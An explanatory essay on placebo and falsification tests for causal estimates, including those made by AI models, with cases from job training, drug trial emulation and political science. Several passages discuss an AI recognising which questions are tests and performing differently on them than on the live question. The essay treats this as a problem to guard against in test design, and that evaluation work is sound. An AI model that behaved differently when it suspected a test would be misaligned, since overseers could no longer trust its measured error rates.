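Researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to imagine being a customer looking at a grocery product. For 40 products, they varied the current price at random from zero to twice the normal price. In one question, they asked the model what the customer had paid last time. A randomly chosen current price can't change what the customer paid earlier, so the past price is a placebo outcome. But the higher the current price, the higher the past price the model gave. Its answers for the price of a competing product and the number of days until expiry also rose.

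The model seems to have treated the price as a clue about the shop. That would be reasonable for real shops, where expensive products tend to have expensive rivals, but it ruins the experiment because more than the price has changed. It also led to implausible sales, with simulated customers buying more as the price rose from a low level and then less as it rose further. About 1,000 people who answered a similar survey bought less as the price rose across the whole range.

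The low-emission zone could mislead an AI in the same way. The AI may assume a large, polluted city whose council also pays for cycle lanes and asthma clinics when it is told that the city has opened a zone, and a different kind of city when it is told that there is no zone. Part of the 12 percent could come from the difference between those two cities. The department could check by asking in separate sessions for the city's asthma admissions in 2019, once with a zone that opened in 2024 and once without. The answers should be equal. This is a better placebo question than the one about urinary infections, because a wrong assumption about the city would affect the answers for both 2019 and 2024.

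Adding more detail to the question only partly solves the problem. When Gui and Toubia fixed the price of the competing product in questions about Coca-Cola, the simulated customers considered only the price comparison, buying if and only if Coca-Cola cost no more than its rival. Telling the model that the price had been drawn at random, and from what range, worked better. This reduced the error of every GPT model they tested, by between 1 percent and more than 60 percent.

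Their remedy partly conflicts with hiding a placebo, because it works by revealing the experiment. In every question, the department can tell the AI to compare the same city with and without the zone and to hold everything before 2024 fixed. This tells the AI what kind of comparison to make but not which answers should be zero. Nobody has yet shown that this keeps the benefit of full disclosure.

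### What it costs to hide a placebo

*Disguised names* keep the AI from recognising a city or a famous dataset. The department might write "City A" and "respiratory condition 3". For a fair comparison, it has to disguise the live question too, which prevents the AI from using what it knows about local hospitals. In Koyun's study, Claude Sonnet 5's error was 57 percent lower than that of a constant guess when it could see the drug and 46 percent lower when it could not. The AI can also work out what a disguise hides. With the drug hidden, Claude Haiku 4.5 still guessed the right class of drug 45 percent of the time from the rest of the trial plan, compared with 2 percent by chance.

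A *sham intervention* replaces the real one with something inert. Koyun swapped each trial's drug for an unrelated one, using an allergy pill in trials on heart and metabolic disease and a cholesterol drug in the others. In trials against a placebo, an unrelated drug should do almost nothing. Sonnet's predicted effects shrank by an average of 7 percentage points but did not disappear. When the original prediction was 10 points higher, the sham prediction was still about 6 points higher. The rest of the plan still described a trial of the original drug, which may have influenced the predictions, so it is hard to say how much of the remaining effect was a mistake.

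For the zone, a sham could be a new colour for parking permits, but the AI would immediately recognise it as a sham. The department could make it more believable by adding a report that describes its benefits, but the report would give the AI a reason to believe the sham works. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) gave a small language model invented medical evidence in which the word "toaster" stood in for a treatment. After about six mentions, the model's internal activity represented "toaster" as a real medical intervention. If an AI claims an effect after reading such a report, the overseer has misled it, so the claim doesn't reveal the flaw the test is meant to detect.

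A better sham may be to tell the AI that a real city without a zone opened one, and to supply that city's true records. The question then looks almost identical to the live one. But the department has to state a falsehood and cut off the AI's internet access, because one search would reveal that there was no zone. It must also cut off access for the live question, so the AI can't search for information about a new asthma clinic.

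*Mixing* means putting the live question among the placebo questions in random order. Each question needs its own session, because an AI that sees them all in one conversation may notice that most answers are zero and adjust. This mainly takes money and the auditor's time. Rewolinski and colleagues needed 200 runs for each dataset and mention the expense as a reason for testing only one main agent.

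### Fifty-one questions about a low-emission zone

The following protocol is a proposed combination of these pieces. Researchers have tried several of its steps in other settings, but the results below it are invented.

| Step | What researchers have tried |
|---|---|
| Fix the model version, the wording and what counts as claiming an effect | Liu compared agents under fixed instructions with a fixed set of verdicts |
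| Have an auditor write 40 placebo questions and 10 positive controls in the format of the live question | Liu used simulated data with and without a signal, Rewolinski and colleagues used shuffled data, and Koyun used sham drugs; policy questions of this kind are a proposal |
| Mix in the live question and ask each in its own session | Separate runs are standard; hiding a live policy question among placebos is a proposal |
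| Count the claims of an effect | Liu did this for forecasts |
| Ask the AI afterwards which questions were tests | The UK AISI case study does this for safety tests; using it to adjust an error rate is a proposal |

Every question comes with yearly admissions for one city and two neighbours. Twenty placebo questions cover illnesses that exhaust fumes don't affect, and 20 cover asthma in cities that never had a zone. For the positive controls, the auditor takes cities without a zone, invents an opening date, and removes 12 percent of the asthma admissions after that date.

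Before asking, the department thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the zone reduced asthma. The AI claims that it did. It also claims an effect in 6 of the 40 placebo questions, or 15 percent, and in 8 of the 10 positive controls, or 80 percent. The department multiplies its prior odds by the ratio of those rates:

(0.30 / 0.70) × (0.80 / 0.15) = 2.3

Odds of 2.3 to 1 are a probability of about 70 percent.

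The department then asks the AI which questions it took to be tests. It picks out the 20 about unrelated illnesses, and all 6 false claims turn out to be among the 20 about asthma. If recognition made no difference, the chance of all six being in that half would be about 1 percent. The live question is about asthma, so the relevant false-claim rate is 6 out of 20, or 30 percent:

(0.30 / 0.70) × (0.80 / 0.30) = 1.14

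The probability is now about 53 percent. Including the easy questions had halved the apparent error rate, even though they didn't test the kind of reasoning the AI used for the live answer.

Both figures are rough because the samples are small. A count of 6 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 15 to 52 percent, which would put the final probability from 70 down to 40 percent even if the 80 percent, based on only ten positive controls, were exact. The auditor's artificial drop may also be easier to spot than a real policy effect. If the AI would detect only half of real effects, the 53 percent falls to 42.

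These probabilities concern whether the zone reduced asthma at all, and are little help in judging whether the reduction was 12 percent. They also depend on the treated city being like the cities in the placebo questions. If its council opened an asthma clinic along with the zone, and the other cities opened none, the AI's error rate in those cities understates its chance of being wrong about this one.

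The department also has to ask the live and placebo questions in the same way. Suppose an official asked the live question five times and passed on the clearest claim of an effect. If repeated answers were independent, an AI with a 30 percent false-claim rate would make at least one false claim in five attempts 83 percent of the time. If the effect were real, the AI would almost always claim it at least once, so the multiplier would be only 1.2 and the probability of a real effect about 34 percent, hardly more than the department believed before it asked. To measure the error rate of this procedure, the auditor would have to ask each placebo question five times too and keep the clearest claim.

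## Whether passing has predicted correct answers

In theory, an estimate that passes a good placebo test is more likely to be right than one that fails. To check this, researchers need both passing and failing estimates of effects that were also measured in experiments. If the tests work, the estimates that passed should be closer to the experimental results.

*Comparing the Performance of Statistical Adjustment Methods By Recovering the Experimental Benchmark* (2020) calls such comparisons RCT benchmarking, after randomised controlled trials. Researchers can keep an experiment's treated group and replace its control group with people from another dataset, or try to reproduce the experiment's result from entirely separate data. Simulated data also have a known answer, but they leave out much of the complexity of real data.

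### LaLonde's job-training data

Robert LaLonde replaced a control group in this way in 1986. The National Supported Work programme, the source of the $1,794 estimate mentioned earlier, offered up to a year of training to people with very poor job prospects, with places assigned at random. LaLonde compared the trainees with respondents to two general surveys, the CPS and the PSID, to see whether standard methods would recover the experimental estimate. As Imbens and Xu (2024) recount in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, the methods mostly failed to do so. The experiment found that training raised men's 1978 earnings by $886, but many of the survey-based estimates were large and negative.

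LaLonde also ran what economists would now call a placebo test, by repeating the analysis with earnings in 1975, before the training, as the outcome. The estimated effect was close to zero with the experiment's own control group, but often large, negative and significant with the survey groups. In his data, comparisons that failed the placebo test also tended to give wrong estimates of the training's effect.

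In 1989 Heckman and Hotz proposed using such tests to choose among methods, and reported that the tests eliminated the estimates that disagreed with the experiment. This is direct evidence that failing a test is informative about whether an estimate is wrong. But Imbens and Xu note that many methods fitted the data reasonably well and the tests offered no clear way to choose among them.

The debate reopened in 1999, when Dehejia and Wahba came close to the experimental estimate using newer methods and a subset of 185 male trainees whose 1974 earnings were also available. Imbens and Xu applied nine adjustment methods to this subset, then used the same methods in a placebo test on 1975 earnings. The figures below come from their *Online Supplementary Materials for Imbens and Xu (2025)*. For the matched samples, they dropped people with no close counterpart in the other group, which also changed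 the experimental estimate.

| Comparison group | Effect in the experiment | Nine estimates of the effect | Nine placebo estimates (should be zero) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPS | $1,794 | $1,023 to $1,729 | −$1,587 to −$1,097 |
| CPS, matched | $1,911 | $1,398 to $2,138 | −$1,689 to −$1,231 |
| PSID | $1,794 | $4 to $2,438 | −$4,347 to −$1,914 |
| PSID, matched | $306 | −$2,038 to −$1,429 | −$4,229 to −$3,456 |

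All 36 placebo estimates are significantly different from zero, so every analysis failed the placebo test. The CPS estimates are still fairly close to the experimental ones, so rejecting every analysis that failed would have meant rejecting some roughly correct answers.

One possible reason is that the main analysis adjusts for 1975 earnings, while the placebo analysis can't because they are its outcome. Imbens and Xu explain that a failed placebo test could therefore mean either that 1975 earnings are an important confounder, which the main analysis adjusts for, or that something unmeasured, such as perseverance, affects both training and earnings. The test can't distinguish between the two. Imbens and Xu suspect that the good CPS results gave researchers false confidence.

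How badly a sample fails the placebo test seems more informative than whether it fails. The matched PSID sample has the largest placebo estimates overall, and its estimates of the real effect are also the furthest off, by $1,735 to $2,344. But the four samples overlap, and the experimental estimates are themselves uncertain, with standard errors of about $670 to $990. The pattern also doesn't hold across methods within the unmatched CPS sample, where the method furthest from the experiment had the second-smallest placebo estimate and the closest method had the third-largest. Those differences are small enough to be noise, so an analyst who picked the method with the best placebo result would have been choosing more or less at random.

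For the female trainees, a placebo test on the number of children they had in 1975 also failed, even though many methods came close to the experimental estimate. Those methods' estimates had large standard errors.

The job-training data can't show whether passing a placebo test predicts a correct estimate, because none of these survey comparisons passed. Imbens and Xu also examine how the size of a lottery prize affected later earnings among people who played in Massachusetts in the 1980s. Six years of earlier earnings provided good placebo outcomes, and the analysis passed easily. Passing makes the estimate more credible, but there is no separate experiment to compare it with.

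### Drug studies that copy trials

Medicine has many more benchmarks. In a *target trial emulation*, researchers write a trial protocol and follow it as closely as health records allow. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) collected 106 pairs of emulations and trials from 49 studies, nearly all about drugs.

The emulations' effects were close to the trials' on average. The typical emulation's effect, expressed as a risk ratio or similar measure, was 0.97 times the trial's (95 percent interval 0.92 to 1.03). But about 41 percent of the emulations differed from their trial by 20 percent or more, and 17 percent differed by a factor that Wang and colleagues had defined in advance as large (below 0.70 or above 1.43).

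They also counted how many differences could be due to chance, using a measure that *Cardiovascular outcomes of semaglutide and tirzepatide for patients with type 2 diabetes* writes as:

Z = (trial estimate − emulation estimate) / √(trial variance + emulation variance)

The two estimates agree if Z is between −1.96 and 1.96. If both studies gave unbiased estimates of the same effect, 95 percent of pairs should agree, but only 79 percent did. Even 79 percent overstates how closely the pairs matched, because imprecise estimates can differ widely and still count as agreeing. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.2 on the log scale, the emulation's risk ratio can be 70 percent too high and still meet the criterion.

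The emulation agreed with the trial in 87 percent of the 62 pairs where it followed the trial's design closely, compared with 68 percent of the other 44.

Wang and colleagues recorded 21 features of each emulation, but not whether it passed a negative control test, so their review can't show whether passing predicts agreement with a trial. A guide for kidney researchers, *Target Trial Emulation to Improve Causal Inference from Observational Data*, presents trial benchmarks and negative controls as two separate ways to gain confidence in a study. Someone could combine them by returning to the same emulations and recording whether each passed a negative control test. Suppose 80 percent of emulations that pass agree with their trial, but only 50 percent of those that fail. If a quarter fail, about 100 independent comparisons would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The 106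 pairs are nearly enough, though several often come from the same study, and any emulation without a negative control would need one.

### Forty-nine political science studies

Chiu, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Panel Analysis under Parallel Trends*, ran the tests on other researchers' published studies. They found 64 studies in three leading political science journals from 2017 to 2023 that relied on parallel trends and a standard regression, and reproduced the main result of 49. Seventeen of the 49 included neither an event-study plot nor a plot of average outcomes over time.

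Forty-four studies had enough periods before the treatment for two tests. Twelve of them (27 percent) failed a joint pre-trend test. For the placebo test, Chiu and colleagues hid the last few periods before the treatment from the model and checked whether it estimated an effect there. It did in 11 studies (25 percent). Chance alone would produce about two failures on each test. Chiu and colleagues considered parallel trends highly implausible in at least six studies. They were less worried about some other failures, because a trivial deviation can be statistically significant in a large sample.

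The 25 percent failure rate is far above the 3 percent that Dreber and colleagues found among placebo tests published in economics journals. The fields and tests differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But part of the gap is probably because Chiu and colleagues reported every result, including failures.

They then applied a version of Rambachan and Roth's ranges to the 42 studies with at least three earlier periods. When they used the last placebo estimate before the treatment as a measure of the bias and subtracted it, half of the studies had an interval that included zero. When they next let the bias change from one period to the next by up to half the largest change seen before the treatment, only eight studies (19 percent) could still rule out a zero effect. One of the most robust results was Grumbach and Sahn's finding that Asian candidates for the US Congress get a larger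 share of their donations from Asian donors, which would hold under violations up to 2.5 times the largest one seen before the treatment.

None of this shows how many of the 49 findings are true, because there were no experimental results to check them against. Chiu and colleagues say that the studies outside the group of eight may still be right, but that their data can't rule out a zero effect if parallel trends is slightly off. The pass rate isn't enough to work out the number of true findings either. If sound studies fail the placebo test 5 percent of the time, an overall failure rate of 25 percent could come from very different numbers of flawed studies, depending on the power of the test.

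| Power of the placebo test | Share of all studies that are flawed | Share of passing studies that are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 27% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 80% | 75% |

### From "passed" to "trustworthy"

Even if the low-emission zone analysis passes every test, the health department must accept four more premises before it can trust the 12 percent estimate. The tests must cover the flaws that matter, the zone must resemble the cases used for testing, an average error rate must apply to this one event, and whoever produced the estimate must have worked the same way on the tests and on the real question. Someone who is 90 percent sure of each premise, and treats them as independent, should be only 66 percent sure that all four hold.

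The tests could miss a new asthma clinic. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects via Dynamic Panel Data Methods* (2024) describes a subtler flaw that they could also miss, which arises from how places come to be treated. Suppose councils open a zone when their cities' asthma admissions were unusually high over the past two years, 2022 and 2023. Some of those cities just had bad luck, which added 40 admissions in each year. Because the increase is the same in both years, the gap between these cities and the others is steady, and the pre-trend test detects nothing. In 2024 their luck returns to normal, and admissions fall by 40 even if the zone has no effect.

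The best reply is that a longer record would expose this flaw, because the gap would jump between 2021 and 2022. The department can also ask how the council decided. Chiu and colleagues argue that finding no pre-trend isn't enough to make parallel trends credible, and that researchers should also give a reason to think the treatment's arrival was unrelated to how outcomes would have changed without it. The tests then need to cover only the flaws that are plausible given how this zone came about.

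LaLonde's data provide a counterexample to the premise about resemblance. A researcher who had seen only the good CPS results for the 185 men might have trusted the same methods on the full group of 297 men from the same programme. For that group, the nine methods gave estimates between −$946 and −$271, whereas the experiment found a gain of $886. The data for the full group lack earnings from 1974, but that can't be the main reason the estimates were so far off, because when Imbens and Xu left those earnings out of the analysis of the 185 men, the estimates were still between $703 and $1,429.

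A researcher can respond by choosing a benchmark as close as possible to the question being studied. The guide for kidney researchers describes a comparison of two kinds of blood-pressure drug in people with advanced kidney disease. The investigators first reproduced the results of trials in people with moderate kidney disease before extending the analysis to advanced disease. This is much better than using a benchmark from an unrelated field, but it still assumes that doctors choose between the drugs in the same way when patients are sicker. *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies* (2025) lists methods that compare observational and trial results in successive subgroups of patients, which can show where the two disagree. It also cites work on the limits of what a trial can validate.

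An estimated average effect can also be nearly right when many of the subgroup estimates behind it are badly wrong. In the CPS sample, one method estimated an average effect of $1,550, close to the experiment's $1,794. But its estimates for trainees with particular characteristics ran from −$5,667 to $7,102, while the corresponding experimental estimates ran from −$236 to $3,817.

A method's error rate can also differ between events. In an invented record of 50 earlier zones, a method was wrong about 5, an error rate of 10 percent. In 40 of those cities nothing else changed, and the method was wrong about 2. The other 10 opened a zone as part of a wider health programme, and the method was wrong about 3. If the department knows that its own city had such a programme, the relevant rate is 30 percent.

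An error rate from past cases can sensibly be applied to the estimate for this zone, even though that single estimate is either right or wrong. An insurer does the same when it sets one driver's premium using the accident rate of similar drivers. The rate is a reasonable starting point for anyone who can't tell the current case apart from the past ones. But requiring past cases to match more closely leaves fewer of them, which makes the rate less certain. With 3 errors in 10 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11 to 60 percent. And unlike the insurer, which eventually learns whether the driver had an accident, the department will never learn what 2024 would have been like without the zone, so it can't correct its choice of comparison cases afterwards.

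It is doubtful that even human researchers behave the same way on both. Every emulation in Wang and colleagues' review came after the trial had published its results, so the researchers could have known the result in advance. Only 35 percent of the studies had a public protocol. Wang and colleagues contrast their findings with an earlier review by Hemkens and colleagues, which covered 16 comparisons where the observational study came first. Those studies overestimated the benefits of treatment, with an average discrepancy of 31 percent for deaths. Knowledge of the trial results may explain the contrast, but many older studies also had weaker designs, and Wang and colleagues attribute most of the discrepancies to poor matching between study and trial. Still, a method's record on trials with known results may overstate its accuracy when the results are unknown.

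Researchers can avoid this by fixing the analysis before the answer exists. The study of the diabetes drugs semaglutide and tirzepatide compared its estimates with one trial that had already reported and with another, SURPASS-CVOT, once that trial's results were available. If an AI supplies code, freezing the code has the same effect. If it supplies only a judgment, the overseer also has to consider whether the AI recognises the test questions or remembers the trial.

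### What a record for AI claims would need

To find out how well passing a test predicts that an AI's counterfactual claims are correct, someone would have to keep a record of the claims, the test results and the experimental answers. Each entry would need the exact question, the model version, and an estimate with an interval, all filed before the experimental results came out. Someone other than the AI's developer should choose the falsification tests, and the record should include their results with standard errors. Each entry would also have to describe the case in enough detail for a later reader to judge whether a new question resembles it. The record would have to include failed and abandoned attempts, because a record of passes alone would have the reverse of the gap in LaLonde's data.

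Such a record would still lean towards questions that people can settle by experiment, such as the effects of drugs, advertisements and training programmes. Few cities would let a lottery decide whether they get a low-emission zone, and nobody can randomise an event like German reunification. Some governments allocate programme places by lottery, and those cases would be the closest available to the department's question.

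It is unclear whether anyone had compiled a record like this by October 2026, though published work contains pieces of one. Koyun's study has both real trial results and sham drugs, so the next step would be to check whether the predictions that did well on the sham drugs were also closer to the trial results, ideally using trials too recent to be in the models' training data. Liu's tests and those of Rewolinski and colleagues measure false claims, but neither includes an experiment on a real intervention.

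An institute could start by asking several models about trials that are still running and storing the answers where the developers can't reach them. If passes and failures differed as much as in the drug emulation example, about a hundred independent trials would be enough to show the difference. The main drawback is that the institute would have to wait for the trials to finish, and by then developers may have replaced the models it tested.
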